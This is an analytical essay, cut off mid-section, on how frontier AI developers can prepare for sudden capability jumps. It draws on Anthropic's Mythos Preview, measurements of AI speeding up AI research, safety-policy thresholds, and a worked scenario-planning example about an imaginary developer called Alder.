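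Epoch AI distinguishes two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and working out how to exploit it. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but it is less clear how much better it was at finding them. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were searching for flaws much more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, tried Mythos Preview, and it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

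A developer can therefore know that a jump has happened without knowing how much it will matter outside the laboratory. Anthropic had to decide what to do with the model before anyone had most of this evidence.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be very capable. It was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before allowing staff to use the model widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

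After testing Mythos's cybersecurity skills, Anthropic decided against a general release. It started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations that maintain important software access to the model on the condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. This gave defenders a chance to repair some of their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic monitored how these partners used Mythos but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because a defender testing a system often has to do what an attacker would do. When it released Opus 4.7 to everyone, it did block high-risk requests, partly to learn how it might release a model like Mythos more widely.

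This response seems sensible, and Anthropic worked it out within weeks. But the company states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model was not based on its safety policy. Managers made the most important choice of the episode on their own judgement, even though everyone in the industry had been discussing the danger for years. They might have chosen differently if a rival had been about to release a similar model or the company had needed the income.

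The response also depended on how far behind Anthropic's rivals were. By June OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which was close to the early version of Mythos Preview in cybersecurity but well short of the April version. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had a head start, but Anthropic could not control how long it would last.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A one-off jump of five months disrupts a developer's plans, but the developer can then catch up. If AI is speeding up AI research, catching up gets harder every month.

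In April Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump. The company interviewed the people behind the advances that went into Mythos Preview, who reported little help from the models available at the time. It also followed up on early stories that Mythos Preview itself had made major discoveries, and found that each contribution was smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

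By the autumn, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to an estimate reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks studying the company with access to internal data. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

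METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how it analysed the tests. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

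METR had better evidence than this, but the public cannot see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Even with access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very unsure how to interpret much of it.

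Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress at the same rate before and after it. Anthropic's recent unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. An outside forecaster using public data could therefore still be describing a one-time jump when the company's managers could see that the rate of progress had increased.

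Part of the disagreement is about how much faster researchers have to work for overall progress to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a simple way to estimate this. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) AI models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each accounts for half of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers have to improve methods three times as fast for overall progress to double.

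Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so finding improvements three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates a range of four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI now makes them about twelve times as productive.

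Anthropic's calculation in April was much less favourable to AI. Staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity at the time, and the company estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. In Cotra's framework, this is closer to a cube root than a square root. If staff really are twelve times as productive, the square root implies that overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast as it was, while the cube root implies about 1.6, so two people can agree on how much AI helps a researcher and still disagree on whether progress has doubled.

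OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. These figures measure the work the agents completed more than what the research achieved. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

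Tasks that AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up research overall. If agents did 46 per cent of research work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would still take 54 per cent as long as before, so it would be less than twice as fast. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave the most sceptical account. In an October report, described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), it found no significant speed-up in the company's progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in how it organised the work.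 A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The three companies may be in different positions, since they have different models and use them differently. Faster research also takes time to produce a better model, so a company's researchers could speed up several months before its index does. The evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is fairly good, but the evidence that it has doubled the pace is weaker, and nobody outside the companies can say much about how long the faster pace will last.

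To get better evidence, Sarma and colleagues at RAND want developers to measure the share of their research that AI has automated, in a standard format that they could exchange. But the researchers expect each company to hesitate, because the figures could help its competitors or attract regulators.

### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers mostly plan for dangerous capabilities by setting capability thresholds, which are levels that require stronger safeguards. They test each new model to see whether it has reached one.

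Anthropic plans for capability jumps through its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the higher one if it can help experts create new weapons that could be far deadlier than COVID-19. Another threshold concerns AI research. In April 2026, a model would have reached it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

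OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) calls for safeguards before release if a model has "High" capability, and during development as well if it has "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests designed to warn early that a model is approaching one. Both policies cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

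The main advantage of a threshold is that the company chooses it before it has a valuable model waiting for release. A manager who has just spent a fortune on training has a strong incentive to judge the dangers acceptable. If the company has already published the level at which it would act, he has to argue that the model is below that level, and outsiders can check his argument.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has worked roughly like this, although slowly. In April the company judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.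 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

By then Anthropic had changed the wording. In Cotra's paraphrase of the July policy, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI doing AI research is a plausible cause. At the start of November, Anthropic said in the filing for its public share offering that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. Anthropic announced in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

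Including expectations was a good change, because a company that waits until it has measured a doubling will start preparing late. It also makes it easier to dispute whether the threshold has been met. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say in which month progress passed a factor of two. But the dispute was at least about a number that Anthropic had published, and without that number the company could have called its research "significantly faster" indefinitely.

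The other thresholds are hard to measure too. For years Anthropic relied on tests to rule out a dangerous ability, because a model that failed simple research tasks could not automate research. Mythos Preview passed the levels Anthropic had set for top human performance on all of those tasks, so the tests could no longer rule out that ability.

That left more to opinion. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar, earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other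 evidence had appeared since.

A threshold can also be badly worded. Anthropic admits that, on a literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help" to experts who might build new weapons, because they make almost any expert more productive. The company meant something like constant access to a world-leading specialist, and it plans to rewrite the threshold to match. This is reasonable, but a company that can reinterpret a threshold after testing a model loses some of the advantage of fixing it in advance.

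The commitments attached to thresholds can also change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The argument for this is that a developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, some of which may be less careful, without making the world safer. The argument against it is that if every company waits for the others, none may stop at a threshold that should halt development. In November the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic no longer promises to slow down, but it can still choose to, and at the end of November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

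### What thresholds leave out

Capability thresholds apply to a developer's own models, but much of the danger from a jump depends on what other people can do. Suppose a developer finds that its new model's cybersecurity skills are seven months ahead of expectations. If the nearest rival is a year behind, it would make sense to give defenders a long head start. If the rival is two weeks behind, the developer may do more good by telling software companies which flaws to repair first. A threshold alone would call for the same safeguards in both cases, because the model's capabilities are the same.

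The policies cover rivals to a limited extent. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause covers when OpenAI may relax its rules, but not how a rival would react to news of a jump at OpenAI or how OpenAI should respond in turn. Some developers have started to propose shared limits, which would make these reactions easier to predict.

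Governments could also upset a developer's plans. A government that learns of a powerful model might want it for its own security services, forbid the developer from offering it abroad, or order the developer to protect power stations and hospitals first. These demands could conflict, and a second government might make different ones. Managers cannot predict which demand will come first by testing the model's abilities.

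The thresholds are also written as if a company could deal with them one at a time. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a few weeks to judge whether the model could help make weapons, whether it might take harmful actions on its own, whether it could automate research, and how it would affect cybersecurity. Only some of these raised serious concern, so Anthropic's existing safeguards covered much of what it needed. Anthropic also admits that late in testing it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. A jump past several thresholds at once would have given the same specialists much more work.

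Sarma and colleagues suggest that triggers could also be used to update scenarios. Planners would have to revise any scenario in which advanced AI is still a long way off if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research. Such a trigger would change what a company expects of AI in general, whereas a capability threshold changes the safeguards on one model. Similarly, Shell's planners wanted managers to rethink the oil market before they made decisions about any particular refinery.

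### The developers' official future

AI developers publish large parts of their official future, which Shell's managers in 1971 mostly took for granted and left unspoken. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People would still supervise it, and OpenAI hopes it will help make AI safe as well as more capable.

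In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic describes the world as on course to develop superhuman systems rapidly, and finds it "alarming" that this could happen without stronger safety measures across the industry. Google DeepMind's October report suggested steadier progress, but Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier labs expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years.

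Anthropic's staff share these expectations. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), the company reported that 91 per cent of employees who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. The employees know more about the technology, but people who expect it to change the world are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic.

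Shell's planners had to persuade managers that a long period of steady growth was about to end, whereas Anthropic's staff already accept that the world may soon change dramatically. That should make them easier to talk to about capability jumps, but it does not mean they will anticipate the next one. METR's team and Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent researcher on AI risk, think about rapid AI progress for a living, yet Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

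Expecting dramatic change can make a jump easier to overlook. A model that arrived five months early would shock a manager who believed in steady progress, but a manager who already expects superhuman AI within a few years may see the early arrival as good news about the schedule. That manager may not ask whether the security team can still finish in time without the five months it was counting on.

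## Shell's method applied step by step to an AI developer

Suppose an imaginary frontier developer called Alder wants to use Shell's method to prepare for a capability jump. All figures about Alder are invented. It finishes training a large new model every six months, with the current model due in three months and the next one in nine. Alder's managers expect the next model to be the first to cross the cybersecurity capability threshold in the company's safety policy. The planning team wants to know what would happen if the current model crossed it.

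### Writing down the official future

The team begins with private interviews, as Shell's later planners did. It asks the heads of research, security, release, policy and finance what each of them is counting on to happen, and by when. Asking whether AI will change the world would reveal little, because they all think it will.

The answers conflict. Research expects the first model with dangerous hacking ability in month 9, and finance has budgeted for sales of it from month 10. Security is working from last year's schedule and will not finish its new defences against theft until month 14. Alder therefore plans to sell the model for four months before it can properly protect it. This gap arose because each head made a sensible plan and assumed the other dates were compatible with it.

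The team finds that the dates depend on three beliefs that nobody has examined for some time: progress is smooth, Alder will get a warning from tests before a model becomes dangerous, and Alder will be in the lead.

OpenAI has published a belief like the first one, and the strategy based on it. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to arrive in one sudden step. OpenAI now sees AGI as a point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is sudden, a developer should treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2. Releasing the current system teaches a developer how to make the next one safe if progress is continuous. OpenAI admits that it could be wrong, in which case its policy of gradual release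 would lose much of its justification.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, objects in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that the meaning of "continuous" is unclear. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more precise. It assumes no large, discontinuous jumps in capability as long as computing power and research effort rise continuously. A company that puts ten times as much computing power into a single training run could satisfy this assumption and still see capability jump within a short time. The paper also assumes that AI may speed up AI research, which would make research effort rise faster.

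When Alder's head of research calls progress smooth, the team asks what it is smooth in relation to. The head of research means in relation to computing power, but the head of security has been taking it to mean smooth from month to month.

This step carries over from Shell almost unchanged but takes less time. Joseph Jaworski spent six months interviewing more than 100 Shell executives, while Alder's team can talk to five people in a week. The team does have to look for something different, because Shell's managers shared a picture of steady growth, while Alder's agree about the distant future but contradict each other about next year.

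### Sorting what is coming from what is open

The team then looks for predetermined elements. The clearest is the model already in training. Alder has chosen its size and its data, and much of the computation is done, so the model is like rain that has already fallen on the upper Ganges. Alder's rivals presumably have unreleased models too. The team cannot test them, but it can assume that the best public model is some months behind the best one in existence.

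Computing capacity that companies have already ordered is another predetermined element, though a less certain one. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the computing power behind the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's is probably feasible by 2030. Shortages of electricity, chips or data could slow this growth. The paper also cites research showing that average performance across many tests is fairly predictable from computing power. That makes some overall improvement close to predetermined, but it doesn't show which abilities will improve most.

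The cost of a given ability is also falling quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (small chunks of text) when it came out in late 2022. Less than three years later, a faster and better model cost about $0.04. The paper estimates that prices generally fall about tenfold a year. If that continues, an attack that costs $100,000 in computing today will cost $1,000 in two years. Alder's release team had been relying on the high price of its best model to deter most criminals, and it now knows roughly when the price will be too low to do that.

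These elements are useful, but they don't last as long as Shell's. The size of Iran's oil reserves constrained its government for decades. A fact about an unreleased model may be out of date within months, so Alder has to repeat this step far more often than Shell did.

An open question is a critical uncertainty only if the answer would change what Alder should do. Alder's decisions this quarter depend heavily on which field sees a sudden jump in AI capability, but little on the year in which AI will outperform people at everything. If the field is cybersecurity, Alder needs to help software maintainers repair flaws. If it is biology, Alder needs specialists to check what the model reveals about making weapons. If it is AI research, keeping the model off the market does not remove the danger, because the riskiest use is inside the company.

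Alder also doesn't know whether it or a rival will reach the capability first. This matters because withholding its model protects very little if a rival already has a similar one. Alder doesn't know how governments will react either.

### Borrowing somebody else's scenarios

Alder could save time by using existing scenarios. The simplest sets vary only one thing, such as when AGI arrives. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the economist Korinek (2023) described one future of business as usual, one in which AGI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives within five, and gave each a probability of more than 10 per cent.

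For Alder, these are first-generation scenarios in Wack's sense. They quantify an uncertainty that everyone in the company already argues about, and the head of security would learn nothing from them about what to do next. They are more useful to a finance ministry, because Korinek ran the three timelines through an economic model. Wages rose at first in all three scenarios, and in the two with AGI they collapsed only as AGI approached. A minister who took rising wages as a sign of business as usual could be badly misled. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* describes a newer exercise that the fund ran in December 2025 with an initiative at Korinek's university.

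Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely good enough. In the intermediate ones, safety is achievable but takes a major scientific effort. In the pessimistic ones, safety is essentially impossible, so nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm.

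This set is closer to what Alder needs, because a developer wrote it about its own choices. Like Wack's first scenarios in France, though, its scenarios call for conflicting strategies. Anthropic also warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs "may be sudden and hard to spot". It therefore proposes acting as though the world may be pessimistic until there is enough evidence that it isn't. That gives managers a rule, which Wack's French scenarios did not. But the scenarios include little about what would make safety hard, so managers have no working model for judging new evidence.

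Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, combines Korinek's three timelines with Anthropic's three levels of safety difficulty to make nine scenarios. The combinations can matter more than the separate questions, since AGI in five years might be welcome if safety is easy but disastrous if it is hard. The group thinks people can reason through about four to six such questions before they need a more complicated method.

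Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 questions, each with three or four possible answers. That gives 15,116,544 combinations, too many to read one by one, so the researchers surveyed experts. They collected 79 responses on how likely each answer was and 42 on how much it would matter. They then removed inconsistent pairs of answers, used a computer to cluster the rest, and wrote four scenarios from the clusters.

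Alder should notice that a very fast rise in AI abilities scored highest in the survey for impact, at 88 out of 100, but only 45 for likelihood, below the more moderate rises. The clusters, however, are almost bound to be first-generation scenarios, because they were built by combining the obvious uncertainties on a huge scale. As Convergence Analysis points out, they are also only as good a guide to the future as the experts' opinions.

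The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations of answers. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five futures, each with two endings and a list of assumptions. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. One company bets on a last, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI becomes a cheap everyday tool. In the other, the run succeeds, rivals hire away the company's researchers, and a competitor matches the model within four months and publishes it. A research collective then breaks the published model's safeguards, and hackers use the unprotected versions.

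The second ending is nearly a decision scenario for Alder. It describes a jump in a world that has stopped expecting one, and it gives a reason the leader's advantage might last only four months. CFG has also taken the next step for its own audience in *AI Preparedness*, which proposes twenty policy options for Europe that are meant to work across all five futures.

But CFG was not writing for developers, and its nine core questions left out two of Alder's main worries: a leap from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, and a company crossing its own safety threshold before its safeguards were ready. CFG treated both as causes of other developments. It also kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group to protect its independence, which was reasonable but probably made such gaps more likely.

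The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) combines six critical uncertainties into five futures. It leaves out any response by the UK government so that officials can test policies against those futures. A developer cannot leave out its own actions as neatly, because its models are part of the future it is describing.

Alder decides to write its own scenarios, and only three. In the main one, the model in training turns out to be six months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, and a rival is eight weeks behind. The other two serve the same purpose as Shell's phantoms. In one, the jump comes after 24 months, and in the other it doesn't come at all.

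### What the current plan needs

Before showing managers the main scenario, the team works out what would have to go right for the existing plan to succeed. It settles on three conditions and asks the five heads to agree on a rough chance for each:

- Progress stays smooth for the next two years (0.7).
- Alder's tests give a warning before a model becomes dangerous (0.6).
- No rival crosses the threshold before Alder's safeguards are ready (0.5).

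If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. Most of the heads had thought of the plan as the normal case and a jump as the exception, but by their own estimates the plan will probably fail on at least one condition.

The conditions probably aren't independent, though. If progress jumps, Alder's tests are more likely to be out of date, and a rival may well have made the jump. Suppose that with smooth progress the tests work 75 per cent of the time and Alder keeps its lead 65 per cent of the time, while after a jump the figures are 25 and 15 per cent. The overall chances are still 60 and 50 per cent. But the chance that everything goes right rises from 21 to 34 per cent, and the chance that everything goes wrong rises from 6 to 19 per cent.

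The second figure matters more to whoever has to prepare for the bad case, though a manager who looked only at the first would think that dependence had made the plan safer. If the failures happen together, Alder cannot assume that good tests will make up for a lost lead, or that a long lead will give it time to improve the tests.

Dependence between the conditions can also lower the chance that all three hold. For example, smooth progress may make it easier for rivals to follow, so that Alder keeps a long lead only when it surprises everyone. With the heads' three estimates fixed, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent, depending on how the conditions are related.

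The argument is weaker here than it was at Shell. The oil discoveries in Shell's "three miracles" scenario had far less than a 21 per cent chance of happening. Shell's exploration staff had also drilled many wells before they estimated the odds of finding oil, whereas Alder's heads have seen only a few jumps, and their own decisions affect some of the chances. The team therefore treats the 21 per cent estimate as grounds for writing a second plan, but not for announcing that the first will fail.

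### Choosing when to prepare

The second plan is a six-month programme to protect the model from theft, build filters that block attacks and recruit software maintainers who could use the model for defence. Alder can start it now or wait for clearer signs. The table gives the loss in each world in tens of millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets. All the figures are invented.

| Strategy | Jump in 3 months | Jump in 24 months | No jump | Largest regret |
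|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 (0) | 30 (5) | 30 (30) | 30 |
| Wait | 100 (80) | 25 (0) | 0 (0) | 80 |

The programme costs 5 a month, or 30 in all. If the jump comes after three months, Alder has spent 15 and suffers another 5 in damage because its safeguards are only half finished. If it has done nothing by then, it loses 100 through emergency work, a cancelled launch and preventable attacks. If the jump takes 24 months and Alder has waited, it can run the programme later for 25, because by then it will know more about what it needs.

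The largest regret from preparing now is 30, against 80 from waiting. A cautious board might choose to prepare on that basis alone, but this would be a poor way to decide if an early jump were very unlikely. Suppose the chances of the three worlds are 5, 25 and 70 per cent. Preparing now then loses 29.5 on average and waiting loses 11.25. By preparing now, Alder would be accepting more than twice the average loss to avoid a regret that had a one in twenty chance of occurring.

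Alder could do better with a third strategy, which is to start only the slow parts of the programme, such as ordering security hardware, and leave the rest until it sees a sign of trouble. Suppose this strategy loses 40, 27 and 8 in the three worlds. Its largest regret is then 20, lower than that of either other strategy. If the chance of a jump in 24 months stays at 25 per cent, it also has the lowest average loss when the chance of an early jump is between about 10 and 41 per cent. The heads of research and finance can therefore disagree about the odds within that range and still agree to order the hardware now.

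Minimising the largest regret is also a bad rule when every option is terrible. If an early jump caused a loss of 1,020 with preparation and 1,100 without it, the regrets in that column would still be 0 and 80. A board that saw only the regrets would not see that it would lose more than 1,000 in an early jump whatever it chose. It should be discussing whether to finish training the model, which the table does not include as an option.

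The result also depends on whose losses Alder counts. Most of the loss of 100 might fall on hospitals and businesses that attackers break into. If Alder counted only its own share, and that share were 25, the largest regret would be 5 for waiting and still 30 for preparing now, so the recommendation would reverse. Shell would have borne most of the cost of an unneeded refinery, so its managers could more or less trust a calculation based on the company's own money, but Alder's managers can't.

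### Actions and signposts

Each function now needs something to do at once, and a signpost that tells it when to do more. The figures are again invented.

| Function | Start now | Signpost | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Test the model every two weeks during training | A half-trained model is four months ahead of its expected score | Limit staff access until security has reviewed it |
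| Security | Order hardware with long delivery times | The upgrade falls six weeks behind the training schedule | Delay the next training run |
| Release | Sign agreements with 20 software maintainers | The model exploits a flaw that defeated every earlier model | Give maintainers access first and drop the launch date |
| Policy | Find a named contact in each of two governments | A rival restricts access to a new model | Brief both governments within 48 hours |
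| Finance | Set aside enough cash for a three-month delay | An unreleased model accounts for over 10 per cent of forecast sales | Move the release decision from the launch team to the board |

The table has a finance row because a manager who needs the money will find it hard to interpret a test result impartially. Cash reserves reduce that pressure, though nobody can remove it entirely.

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an essay about another imaginary developer called "Magma", helps with the security row because it looks for preparations that benefit most from an early start. Security features built into chips are a good example. A developer has to persuade hardware companies to add them, and then somebody has to attack them repeatedly to find their weaknesses, so the developer can't get them in the week after a jump, however much it spends.

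The rest of the essay's advice needs more care. It recommends that Magma increase its models' abilities at nearly full speed until AI has roughly tripled the speed of AI software research, and that it spend most of its safety effort preparing for later dangers. This relies on the judgement that systems before that point pose little extreme risk. The essay also suggests that this tripling might make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate this autumn was that overall progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast. A real developer following Magma's plan could already be past the point where its simple rules stop applying.

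Work on agreements with outsiders also needs to start early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, such as deals to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before rapid progress begins. The same probably applies to Alder's smaller agreements. A rival may promise to warn software maintainers before it releases a dangerous model if neither company knows yet who will have one first, but it has less reason to promise this once it is ahead.

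Signposts are harder to choose for AI than for oil. Shell could watch tanker rates and export figures, which did not become less reliable as the market tightened. The Government Office for Science expects AI systems to become harder to evaluate as they become more capable, so a signpost that depends on Alder's tests may fail just when Alder needs it. The table therefore also uses a rival's behaviour, a construction schedule and a sales forecast. Korinek's proposed indicators include test scores, investment, adoption and labour-market trends, but the last would change far too late to help a developer.

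### Writing the plan out as a story

A plan can look complete in a table and still fail when somebody works through it day by day. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, calls working through a plan this way scenario scrutiny. It tests one plan, whereas scenario planning explores a range of futures. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and to keep asking what happens next.

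Alder tries it on the release team's plan to give defenders a head start. On day 0, tests show that the model can exploit serious flaws. On day 10, the 20 maintainers get access, and by day 20 they have found 400 flaws. They can repair 40 a week, so 200 are still open about five weeks later, on day 56, when the rival releases its own model and anyone can use it to look for the remaining flaws.

So the head start helps, but repairs are the bottleneck, and the original plan had no money for them. Alder could pay for enough programmers to double the rate of repairs, and the maintainers would then finish just in time. The maintainers should also start with the software that hospitals and power companies use, in case some repairs are late.

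The AI Futures Project also suggests asking whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Alder's story fails this test because a rival that hears about the programme has a reason to launch sooner. If it launches on day 40, even the larger team will have repaired only about 230 flaws. The question can mislead if the writer assumes that everyone is well informed and calculating. A rival's chief executive might also launch early out of pride.

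Scrutiny also exposes what the group calls applause lights, proposals that do little more than state values nobody could object to. Alder's head of policy had promised a "close partnership with governments". In the story, two governments ask for exclusive access on day 12, and nobody at Alder knows what to tell them. The AI Futures Project found a different gap in its own scenario, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree early on to pause AI development. Much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so the group added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed its real policy priorities as well.

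The group acknowledges the method's drawbacks. A detailed story takes a long time to read, and readers can't tell which details matter or which ones the writer is sure of. Writing it can also make one path seem more likely than it is, much as Tetlock's experts overestimated the likelihood of futures they had imagined in detail. The group considers attachment to a single scenario perhaps the biggest risk, and recommends policies that would also work in many others.

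People who write a story about their own plan can usually find a way for it to succeed. Alder therefore has its heads of security and release each write the story that tests the other's plan. Even then, a plausible story in which a plan works shows only that it could work. The AI Futures Project compares such a story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should insist on seeing but which is no reason to award the contract.

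The group has since written its own recommendations as a story, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to SmarterX, an AI consultancy, the 90-page scenario argues for an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Shell's planners, by contrast, left strategy to their managers.

### Two years and three months

Shell's planners took about two years to get from their first, ineffective scenarios to ones that showed managers what they stood to lose, and many managers still had not acted when the crisis came. Alder has less time, since its main scenario begins in three months.

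Even professional AI scenario writers struggle to keep up with the technology. The Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. Its 2026 report cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. CFG had to revise its five futures during the eight months it spent on them, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that anyone could download.

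*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment to show why speed itself is a problem. If the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Technology can speed up without people thinking any faster, which the paper compares to living through the century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

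Shell needed two years partly because its planners had to invent the method as they went along and then persuade managers in dozens of largely independent companies. Alder can copy the method, and the people it most needs to persuade are a small group. They will also find out sooner whether they were wrong. A Shell manager might wait five years to learn whether a refinery had been a mistake, while Alder gets a new model every six months and can compare it with what each head expected.

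AI can do some of the work too. In 2024 One Useful Thing, a newsletter by the business professor Ethan Mollick, noted that scenario planning takes a long time to learn and even longer to carry out, and recommended GPT-4o for the most laborious parts. Today's models are much better and could compare the interview notes or draft a story overnight. But managers still have to build the new picture themselves, as Wack insisted, which is hard to speed up.

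Alder therefore has to do the slow work before it knows whether that work will be needed. The first exercise might take six weeks: one for interviews, two for sorting what is predetermined from what is open, one for the plan's conditions and the regret table, and two for writing and challenging the stories. After that, the five heads could spend half a day updating the work at the start of each large training run.

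Developers should also decide in advance who can act on a signpost. If a half-trained model scores far above expectations on a Friday night, the engineer who sees the result needs permission to restrict access without first convincing executives that the official future was wrong.

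## Where the analogy fails: AI developers help to make the future they forecast

Alder's planners treated the model in training as predetermined, much as Shell's planners treated the oil shortage. But Alder had chosen the model's size and training data, and could still stop the run. Treating the jump as predetermined therefore meant assuming that Alder would let the run continue.

### The assumption behind "outlook first, strategy second"

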